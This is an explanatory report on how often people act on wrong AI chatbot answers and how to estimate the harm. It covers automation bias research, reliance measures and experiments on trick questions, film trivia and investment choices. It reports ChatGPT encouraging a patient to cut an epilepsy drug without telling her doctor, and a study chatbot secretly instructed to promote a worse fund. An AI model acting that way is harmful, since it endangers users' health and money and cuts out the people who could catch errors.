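# How often people act on wrong AI answers, and how to estimate the harm

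## What does it mean to act on a wrong AI answer?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot sometimes give fluent answers that are wrong. A wrong answer does harm only if somebody believes it or acts on it. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists and engineers began studying how people respond to errors by autopilots and cockpit alarms, and most of the terms used today come from their work.

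Medicines are a good example because patients already ask chatbots about them. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, reports that patients now ask AI tools about their symptoms instead of Google, and that some use the tools to critique their medication plan. The answers are mostly right. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* graded chatbot statements against fact sheets from a specialist centre and found a mean accuracy of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. But dosing mistakes do occur. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications*, one of four experts found a wrong dosing frequency for apixaban, a common blood thinner, in some versions of ChatGPT's instructions.

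Suppose that a man on apixaban, which patients normally take twice a day, asks a chatbot how often to take it, and the reply is "once a day". For that reply to injure him, six things have to be true:

1. The answer is wrong.
2. He reads it.
3. He believes it.
4. He acts on it, and leaves out the evening tablet.
5. Nobody catches the mistake in time.
6. A loss follows: he has a clot that the missing tablets would have prevented.

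Each step between the wrong answer and harm can fail to happen. He may skim past the sentence, or remember what the pharmacist told him. He may believe the reply but take the evening tablet anyway, because it is already in his pill box. His daughter may notice the leftover tablets. Even if he misses a few doses, he may not have a stroke, since most people who miss a few doses of a blood thinner do not have one that week. The error rate, meaning the share of answers that are wrong, therefore doesn't measure harm, and any estimate of expected harm has to quantify the steps in between.

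Hospitals have counted medication errors and the injuries they cause separately for decades. *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* covers 379 hospital admissions and reports 530 medication errors in 10,070 orders. Five of the 530, or 0.9%, led to an injury. Relias Media's *MedMARx report may aid in error prevention* describes a larger but rougher count of 41,296 errors that 184 US facilities reported for the year 2000. Of these, 97% did no harm, and about three in ten never reached the patient. The standard American index of medication errors, from NCC MERP (2022), also distinguishes errors from harm, with categories that run from circumstances that could cause an error, through errors that do not reach the patient, to errors that may have contributed to a death. In a table of examples from AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, a forgotten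 multivitamin is near the harmless end, and a daily order of warfarin for a patient who takes it every other day is considerably higher.

The 0.9% can't be applied to chatbots, because several people handle a hospital drug order and can catch an error before it reaches the patient. Their chance of catching it depends heavily on where it starts. According to *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (1995), staff intercepted 48% of errors that started at the ordering stage and none that started when the patient was given the drug. Someone alone at home, taking tablets on a chatbot's advice, is already at that last stage. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) notes that chatbots now give patients prescription-level advice, often with no physician involved.

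In some cases, every step seems to hold. *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (Straits Times, 2026) describes Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy who cut her daily dose of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine from 400 milligrams towards zero with ChatGPT's help. Doctors called this unsafe and said it could trigger seizures. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) adds that when Wan asked about cutting pills without telling her doctor, ChatGPT replied with an enthusiastic yes. Such advice shuts out the person best placed to catch a mistake. Her parents are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that no court has yet tested the claim that the taper contributed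 to her death. Even if the claim is right, one case can't show how often this happens.

### Reliance, trust and automation bias

Reliance is the act of using an AI answer in one's own decision. Trust is an attitude, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects others to act well. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other things also affect the decision, such as the wish to save time. For example, a tired nurse can doubt a tool and still use its figure.

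Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, or delegating a decision that the system cannot make well. The term doesn't imply blame here, so the man who leaves out his evening tablet overrelies whether or not he could have checked the answer. Underreliance is rejecting an answer that was right and would have helped. If the chatbot correctly warns the same man that taking ibuprofen with apixaban raises his risk of bleeding, and he takes the ibuprofen anyway, he underrelies. Telling people to distrust all AI answers is therefore a poor remedy, because it replaces one kind of mistake with the other.

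Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, and it produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice despite having better information, such as when a medicine box says "twice a day" and a man follows a chatbot's different instructions. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine did not mention it. For example, a patient asks a chatbot how to take Paxlovid, a COVID-19 antiviral, and takes it with verapamil, a heart drug he is already on, because the chatbot gave him a correct schedule but did not mention that the combination is dangerous.

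Omission and commission errors can be hard to tell apart. Etkin and Joralemon cite a study in which the investigators asked ChatGPT directly about Paxlovid and verapamil, and it replied that there was no interaction. Taking both drugs because of that reply would be a commission error, but the result for the patient would be the same as with an omission error. "Acting on a wrong answer" has to cover both, including cases where the person carries on as before. NCC MERP similarly counts an omission in a hospital as an error that reaches the patient.

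### Where the ideas came from

The early cases involved machines that steer, monitor and raise alarms. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, two American human factors researchers, named both failures. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, and they found that false alarms commonly cause it. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. On this view, some apparent carelessness by operators stems from decisions made by the people who introduced the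 automation.

In the same decade, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what they called automation bias. Skitka's report to NASA in *Automation* describes an experiment that separates the effect of the machine from ordinary inattention. Eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave prompts that contradicted the instruments on another six.

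| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong prompts followed (of 6) | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other events (of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. They also followed 65% of the wrong prompts, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. They still did better overall, because the aid was usually right. The aid prevented many errors but introduced some that students rarely made without it. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the new errors do, which a count of right and wrong responses doesn't measure.

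The students trusted the aid less than its accuracy warranted. On average they guessed that its directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who guessed a higher failure rate tended to make fewer errors, but the correlations were between −0.28 and −0.44, so a student's guess only weakly predicted what that student would do.

Professional pilots behaved in much the same way as students in a laboratory. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system announced an engine fire that did not exist. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and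 that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. This mismatch is a strong reason to measure what people do and not just what they say they would do. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals.

### The judge-advisor design

Most experiments on AI advice use a version of a design that psychologists developed to study advice between people. In this design, the participant is called the judge and the source of advice is called the advisor. The judge answers a question alone, sees the advisor's recommendation, then answers again. The experimenter knows the correct answer and controls when the advice is wrong.

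The first answer shows whether the AI caused the mistake. Suppose the false advice on the apixaban question is "once a day". If a participant first answers "twice a day" and switches after seeing the advice, the advice changed the decision. Another participant who answers "once a day" from the outset and keeps that answer ends up just as wrong, but the AI did not cause the mistake. Researchers who record only final answers cannot tell these cases apart, a weakness that Ibrahim and colleagues point out in much of the literature. Some experimenters drop the first answer and compare people who see advice with a separate group who see none. These designs produce several measures of reliance.

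The design measures the middle of the chain, where a person believes the advice and acts on it. The experimenter puts the advice in front of participants, so they almost certainly read it. The experiment also doesn't include later steps, such as a pharmacist catching the error or a patient having a stroke. Asking for a first answer makes participants think before they see the advice, whereas the man in the kitchen asked the chatbot because he had not worked out an answer. That could make reliance lower in the laboratory than at home. Low stakes could raise it, because participants have little reason to check anything.

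### What is different about chatbots

The judge-advisor design suits a system that gives one verdict, such as "fire" or "no fire". Research on AI advice grew quickly around 2020 and mostly used systems of this type. The few later chatbot studies that Ibrahim and colleagues found had largely kept the format, asking people to judge whether a factual statement was true or false, which is quite different from how people ordinarily use chatbots.

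For one thing, the conversations are long. Dupré reports that Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. In an exchange like that, no single message can be labeled "the advice", and after the first few days the user may have no opinions left that they formed without the chatbot. The chatbot can also influence the user by how it frames a problem, well before it recommends anything.

AI answers are also often partly right and partly wrong. A reply about apixaban might explain correctly what the drug is for and which painkillers to avoid, but get the dosing frequency wrong. A reader who follows everything except the frequency has relied on the reply without acting on its error. Researchers have to track reliance claim by claim to record this. Accuracy scores like the 97.6% for Gemini's drug information have the same problem, because they don't show whether an error was in a side remark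 or in the one sentence a patient would act on.

Some questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a partner or change careers, have no agreed answer for an experimenter to check against. Experts can disagree even about whether drug instructions are correct. Three of the four experts who reviewed ChatGPT's text on apixaban judged it factually correct, including the versions in which the fourth thought the dosing frequency was wrong.

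Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging such cases by their outcomes, so that overreliance means relying on the system and not getting the result one wanted. This works even when nobody can mark the answer right or wrong, but it makes the definition depend partly on luck. A patient who follows a chatbot's sound advice and has a stroke anyway would count as overreliant, while one who follows its bad advice to halve his dose and stays well would not. The luck may average out over thousands of users if someone follows them for long enough and has a comparison group. When an answer can be checked, it is simpler to keep the older definition and ask whether the person accepted something false.

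## Which numbers show that a wrong answer changed a decision?

Researchers measure reliance in several ways, and the results can differ widely. In one recent experiment, wrong AI answers misled people 80%, 42% or 14% of the time, depending on the measure.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven trick questions and an optional chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. They adapted the questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

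The first of their three studies took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could use ChatGPT, which was built into the survey page, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. The model was GPT-4o, but its age matters little because the researchers decided which answers it would give. With two follow-up studies and a small extra online sample, the data cover 1,372 people and 9,593 trials (one person answering one question).

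### Three ways to count

On questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong, people opened it 52.8% of the time. Once they had opened it, they gave its answer as their own 79.8% of the time. This is the follow rate:

*Follow rate = final answers that match the AI's advice ÷ cases in which the person saw the advice*

When the chatbot was right, the follow rate was 92.7%.

The 79.8% covers only cases where people asked the chatbot. A company that wants to know how many decisions its wrong answers reach has to multiply that figure by the 52.8% of cases where they asked: 0.528 × 0.798 = 0.42. People therefore asked the chatbot and followed its answer on about 42% of all the questions where it was wrong.

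Neither figure shows whether the chatbot changed anything, because some of those people would have got the question wrong without it. The 121 people who worked alone provide the comparison. They answered 45.8% of questions correctly, so they were wrong on 54.2%. People who had a wrong chatbot available answered 31.5% correctly, so they were wrong on 68.5%. The difference is the effect of a wrong answer:

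*Effect of a wrong answer = share who decide wrongly when the AI is wrong − share who decide wrongly without AI*

When the chatbot was wrong, people's error rate rose from 54.2% to 68.5%, an increase of 14.3 percentage points. When it was right, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 71.0%, a gain of 25.2 points. The chatbot therefore raised average accuracy from about 46% to about 51%, even though it was wrong about half the time.

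### Why 42% shrinks to 14 points

Out of 1,000 questions that the chatbot gets wrong, people ask it and follow its answer on 421. They get 685 of the 1,000 wrong with the chatbot, but would have got 542 wrong working alone. The chatbot therefore adds 143 wrong answers, or about one for every three times people follow it.

The main reason is that Shaw and Nave planted errors that many people make unaided, such as "ten cents". Someone who already believes that answer, asks the chatbot and reads "ten cents" has followed wrong advice, but would have been wrong without it.

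The effect is also an average over everyone who could have used the chatbot, including those who never opened it. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, its effect on them was about 14.3 ÷ 0.528 = 27 points. That assumption looks reasonable, because in the second study people who opened the chat at most once were about as accurate as people who had no chatbot.

The size of the effect therefore depends on the error as well as on the user. If the chatbot had instead made mistakes on questions that everyone gets right alone, and people had asked and followed it just as often, the effect would have been 42 points. Skitka's flight simulator came close to this situation. When the aid was silent, the effect was 38 points (people missed 41% of events, against 3% without the aid). An effect measured with trick questions can't simply be applied to wrong drug doses or invented court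 cases.

The measure also needs a comparison group without AI. It applies to groups, so it can't identify which individuals were misled. It is a net figure, so if a strange answer prompts a few people to think harder and get the question right, they cancel out some of the people it misled.

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. Across all three studies, when people opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count the whole 73.2% as surrender. But some of those people had probably already reached the same tempting wrong answer, and others may have checked the chatbot's reasoning and missed the flaw. The fall in accuracy is good evidence that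 some people did surrender, and 73.2% is best read as an upper limit on how many.

### Measures that use a first answer

Shaw and Nave did not ask people for an answer before they opened the chat. In the judge-advisor design, researchers have that first answer and can see each change of mind directly. The simplest measure of this is the switch rate:

*Switch rate = cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's*

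Studies use different denominators for the switch rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines the "switch fraction" as the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Suppose 100 people answer a question, 60 of them disagree with the AI at first, and 15 of those switch. The switch rate is 25% of the disagreements but 15% of all decisions. The lower figure depends partly on how often people agreed with the AI to begin with, not just on how easily it sways them. With either denominator, the switch rate combines changes for the better with changes for the worse unless researchers report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

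For numerical answers, psychologists use the weight of advice:

*Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*

A score of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Suppose the man on apixaban thinks he should leave 12 hours between tablets, a chatbot tells him 24, and he settles on 18. His weight of advice is (18 − 12) ÷ (24 − 12) = 0.5. The formula doesn't include the correct interval, so he would get the same score if 24 hours were right. The measure is also undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. Averaging the scores hides differences between people, since a group in which everybody moves halfway has the same mean as a group in which half the people adopt the advice completely and half ignore it. If the advice is dangerous only when someone follows it fully, only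 the second group is at risk.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split the switch rate in two, according to who was right at the start:

*Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice*

*Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice*

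Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew whether to trust the advice or their own answer would score 1 on each. The useful figure for harm from wrong answers is 1 minus relative self-reliance, the share of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones after getting wrong advice.

The table shows how these categories apply if the chatbot wrongly says to take apixaban once a day.

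| First answer | Final answer | Counts towards the follow rate? | Category in Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a day (right) | Twice a day | No | Correct self-reliance |
| Twice a day (right) | Once a day | Yes | Overreliance |
| Once a day (wrong) | Once a day | Yes | Left out |
| Once a day (wrong) | Twice a day | No | Left out |

The third row covers cases like the "ten cents" problem, where the AI confirms a mistake the person had already made. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the same rule. Many experimenters still count them as overreliance. That may be reasonable for a study of how people check advice, but it exaggerates how many mistakes the AI caused. Leaving them out can also miss harm, since a chatbot that confirms a patient's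 mistake may stop him from asking a pharmacist.

To try out the two measures, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw an AI's verdict on each and could then change their answer. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the verdict had a relative self-reliance of 72%, so they gave up a correct first answer 28% of the time when the AI was wrong. Their relative AI reliance was just 30%, so they kept a wrong first answer 70% of the time when the AI was right, which made underreliance the more common failure in this group.

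The group in the hotel experiment began with 55.5% of its answers correct. If it did equally well on the reviews that the AI got wrong, then wrong advice turned about 16% (0.555 × 0.28) of all decisions on those reviews from right to wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first study, 45.8% of answers would have been right unaided, and accuracy fell by 14.3 points, a net loss of about 31% of the correct answers. The 31% isn't strictly comparable with the 28%, because people in the hotel experiment saw the advice on every review, while Shaw and Nave's participants opened the chat on only about half of the questions.

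Reporting relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately helps because one can rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right, and a single combined score could have hidden this.

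### Do people tell good advice from bad?

A low follow rate for wrong advice is not much of an achievement if people reject right advice just as often. Researchers therefore look at the gap:

*Gap = follow rate when the AI is right − follow rate when the AI is wrong*

In Shaw and Nave's first study, the gap between how often people followed right and wrong answers was 92.7 − 79.8 = 12.9 points, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling which answers to accept. Someone who follows every answer and someone who follows none both have a gap of zero, although only the first acts on wrong answers. A positive gap also doesn't prove that people examined the advice, since they may just have recognised the answer they already had in mind.

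Some researchers use a single score for "appropriate reliance", which counts both right advice followed and wrong advice rejected. If the AI is usually right, this score can rise just because people follow its advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and explanations made people more likely to follow advice by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong.

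In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that all of these measures judge people's decisions with hindsight. If an AI is right 95% of the time and nothing on the screen suggests that a particular answer is wrong, following it is sensible even when that leads to a mistake. Guo and colleagues credit Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) with a similar distinction between judging reliance by its outcome and judging the strategy behind it.

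To grade the strategy, Guo and colleagues first define a person's reliance level, which is the switch rate among disagreements:

*γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own first answer)*

They then compare four scores:

- The baseline *R₀* is the better of two fixed rules, always following the AI or always following oneself.
- The benchmark *R* belongs to an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks the better bet each time.
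- The constrained benchmark *Rᵐ* is the best that this ideal decision-maker could do while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The actual score is *B*.

The difference *Δ = R − R₀* is the most that a person can gain by choosing case by case. The framework divides the shortfall into two parts:

*Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ*

*Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ*

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

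Suppose a woman and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 familiar questions and a 40% chance on each of 40 unusual ones. Always following the AI would give her 54 + 16 = 70 correct answers, and never following it would give her 30, so the baseline is 70. An ideal decision-maker would follow it on the familiar questions and overrule it on the unusual ones, scoring 54 + 24 = 78. She follows it on 80 questions, which must include at least 20 unusual ones, so the best she could score at that rate is 74. She scores 72 because she overrules it on some familiar questions. *Δ*, the ideal score minus the baseline, is 8, so her reliance loss is (78 − 74) ÷ 8 = 0.5 and her discrimination loss is (74 − 72) ÷ 8 = 0.25. Most of her loss comes from following the AI too often, so she would gain more from a general warning than from help in spotting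 unusual questions.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments, and it changed the interpretation of each. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school entrance questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations had led people to overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions. Accepting nearly every AI answer was therefore close to the best strategy, so it would be unfair to count every wrong answer people accepted as a failure of judgement.

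In the other experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some gave their own prediction before they saw the AI's. They relied on the AI to a degree closer to the ideal than people who saw its prediction from the start, but they were slightly worse at telling when to follow it. This is evidence that asking for a first answer changes the behaviour researchers are trying to measure.

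The framework is better suited to research on improving advice than to estimating harm. It compares people with an ideal user of the AI, but estimating harm requires comparing them with people who have no AI. The woman in the example lost three quarters of the available gain, yet she scored 72, and her own answers would have scored only 30. The method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't fit numerical estimates, where they can choose a value in between. And when every case is unique, as with written reviews, the ideal score is hard to estimate. Guo and colleagues calculate it from the known results, which makes the ideal decision-maker look better than anyone could be in practice. They therefore check their conclusions against a more cautious version.

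### When the follow rate falls and the effect does not

Shaw and Nave's second and third studies show why the choice of measure matters. In both, participants had the chatbot on every question except one, which was randomly placed and served as the comparison.

The second study had 485 participants, about half of whom had only 30 seconds per question. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often (72.3%) as people with no time limit (74.6%), but did worse on almost every other measure. Without AI, for example, their accuracy was 32.6%, against 46.9% for people with no time limit. Across all three studies combined, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points when people worked alone and by 11.3 points when the chatbot was wrong, so a wrong answer reduced accuracy by about the same amount with or without time pressure.

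Time pressure mostly hurt the people who rejected a wrong answer. Among people who asked the AI and got a wrong answer, the share who overrode it and found the right answer fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%. The share who overrode it but were still wrong rose to 13.8%. A follow rate counts both groups as successes because neither followed the AI's wrong answer.

In the third study, 450 people took part online. A little over half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table compares both groups with the first study.

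| | Study 1 | Study 3, no payment or feedback | Study 3, payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate, wrong advice | 79.8% | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Follow rate, right advice | 92.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Gap (points) | 12.9 | 7.6 | 34.5 |
| Correct without AI | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
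| Effect of a wrong answer (points) | 14.3 | 11.7 | 18.7 |
| Share of correct answers lost | 31% | 28% | 29% |

With payment and feedback, the effect of a wrong answer rose from 11.7 to 18.7 points, even though the follow rate for wrong answers fell sharply, the gap more than quadrupled, and people made fewer mistakes overall when the chatbot was wrong. The paid group would have got many more questions right alone, so it had more correct answers to lose. It lost about the same share of them as the unpaid group. A plausible explanation is that payment made people work out the answer when they had no chatbot, and that having one still replaced some of that effort.

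The 7-point rise is uncertain. Its standard error is roughly 5 points because each person answered only one question without AI, and the combined analysis of the three studies puts the rise nearer 4 points. Still, there is no sign that the effect fell along with the follow rate. A developer who tested a similar change in a product and looked only at the follow rate would probably conclude that the chatbot was now doing much less damage, which these figures don't support.

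Shaw and Nave's participants answered puzzles for small stakes in a single session, with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. Some were much easier to mislead than others, with wrong answers followed more often by people who trusted AI more and less often by people who scored higher on a short intelligence test. Regular users may learn which questions a chatbot gets wrong, but participants had little chance to do so in one session.

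### Questionnaires and current practice

Asking people how much they rely on AI would be much easier, but their answers are only a rough guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so self-reports explained about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Confidence is not a much better guide. In Shaw and Nave's first study, access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong. In their third study, people were about as confident on questions where the chatbot was wrong as on those where it was right.

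The effect of a wrong answer is the closest of these measures to harm, but researchers seldom report anything like it. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 reported overreliance, ten reported relative AI reliance and eight reported simple agreement with the AI. Only about five measured how accuracy changed compared with having no advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave a first answer, so the researchers could use their existing data to calculate how many decisions wrong advice changed.

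## How often do ordinary users follow wrong answers in experiments?

In most experiments, ordinary users follow a chatbot's wrong answer more often than they reject it. The effect of a wrong answer varies much more, from about 12 to 53 percentage points, depending largely on how many people would have been right without help and whether they could decline to answer.

### When people can say "I don't know"

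Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would have preferred not to answer. Outside the laboratory, people usually have that option. For example, a man who isn't sure how often to take apixaban can admit it and ring his pharmacist. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) offered the option of not answering in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

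All participants answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Little online text mentions such details, so a language model is likely to invent an answer. Participants could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also consult StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

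In Marcoccia and colleagues' first experiment, people queried the model live, and about 10% of their requests failed. They answered "I don't know" to 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with three stored replies per question and showed one at random when someone asked. In the repeat, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

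In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In one of these experiments, participants also rated their confidence. In another, those who could earn money saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question. The last also included the reminders, but showed the AI's reply automatically.

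Among unpaid participants in these three experiments, AI reduced accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 among unpaid participants and from 37.7 to 73.5 among paid ones. The table shows percentages of questions, first without AI and then with it. The percentage answered wrongly is 100 minus the percentages for correct and "I don't know" answers.

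| Experiment | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong | Rise in wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, confidence ratings, unpaid | 17.3 → 1.4 | 27.6 → 10.0 | 55.1 → 88.6 | 33.5 |
| On request, confidence ratings, paid | 21.1 → 1.8 | 33.4 → 17.3 | 45.5 → 80.9 | 35.4 |
| On request, unpaid | 31.7 → 1.7 | 27.8 → 10.5 | 40.5 → 87.8 | 47.3 |
| On request, paid with reminders | 40.7 → 7.8 | 26.9 → 16.0 | 32.4 → 76.2 | 43.8 |
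| Automatic, unpaid | 34.5 → 1.2 | 27.1 → 7.2 | 38.4 → 91.6 | 53.2 |
| Automatic, paid with reminders | 39.3 → 7.1 | 27.1 → 14.3 | 33.6 → 78.6 | 45.0 |

The AI's replies led users to give wrong answers in place of both correct answers and "I don't know". In the unpaid group that saw replies automatically, wrong answers rose by 53.2 points, about 20 from a fall in correct answers and 33 from a fall in "I don't know". An accuracy score would show only the 20-point fall, because it counts "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. The difference matters for harm because a patient who knows he doesn't know has a reason to read the leaflet, which he loses if he becomes confident in a wrong answer.

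Payment helped somewhat. In the experiment with confidence ratings, paid participants asked the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants. With reminders, payment lowered the average from 5.27 to 4.53. Payment also raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points when AI was available. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments supported this. Paid participants with AI still answered at least 76% of the questions wrongly. Under the payment rule, those who could request advice and saw reminders would have lost about 36 cents each over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI.

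Showing the advice automatically made little difference. Unpaid participants who had to request it did so on 88% of questions, so they usually saw it anyway. Paid participants requested it on only 76%, yet their wrong answers rose by 43.8 points, almost as much as when everyone saw the advice (45.0 points). Perhaps people who would not have asked for the advice mostly ignored it when it appeared. These were separate experiments, so small differences between them could be chance.

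Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool when they gave fewer "I don't know" answers, because the advice was usually wrong. Guo and colleagues' objection about hindsight applies here, because participants got no feedback on their answers and may have been used to chatbots that are mostly right. The experiments are better evidence of what happens when a chatbot fails without warning than of poor judgement by users.

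They also don't provide a follow rate, because the researchers recorded whether answers were correct, not whether they matched the AI's. The scores offer an indirect clue. One of the 18 stored replies described the turtle in the film *Momo* as green, which the researchers accept as correct, and another described the football team's uniform as white with blue trim, which is arguably acceptable. Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 6%, or 11% if the uniform answer counts. Unpaid participants who saw the replies automatically scored 7.2%, so most of them may have copied the replies.

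### A chatbot that recommends the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested investment choices in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, a University of Bayreuth study in which 2,300 online participants acted as investors.

Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods and chose a fixed amount to put into an index fund every time. The investor then picked one of two providers whose funds tracked the same fictitious index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 50 units each time, A is better, because (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7. For someone investing all 100, B is better, by 91.2 to 89.2. B becomes the better choice above about 67 units. Market movements multiply both results equally, so neither the index's performance nor the investor's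 attitude to risk affects which provider is better.

Some investors chose without advice. Others had to send at least one message to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to promote either A or B at random. The investors did not know about the instructions.

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider, compared with 87.2% when the chatbot promoted the better one and 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. So 65.6% followed the bad advice. Since 36.3% chose the worse provider without any advice, the wrong recommendation increased that share by 29.3 percentage points.

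In another version, investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the participant playing the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. This disclosure made no detectable difference, and 35.2% of investors chose the better provider when the bank's chatbot promoted the worse one.

Bad advice reduced accuracy most among the investors who usually chose well without it. Among those investing 67 units or more, 87.7% picked the better provider without advice, but only 48.4% did so when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse one, a fall of 39 points. Among those investing less, the share fell from 28.1% to 15.8%, or 12 points. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people simply looked for the lower management fee, which leads to the right choice for large investments and the wrong one for small investments.

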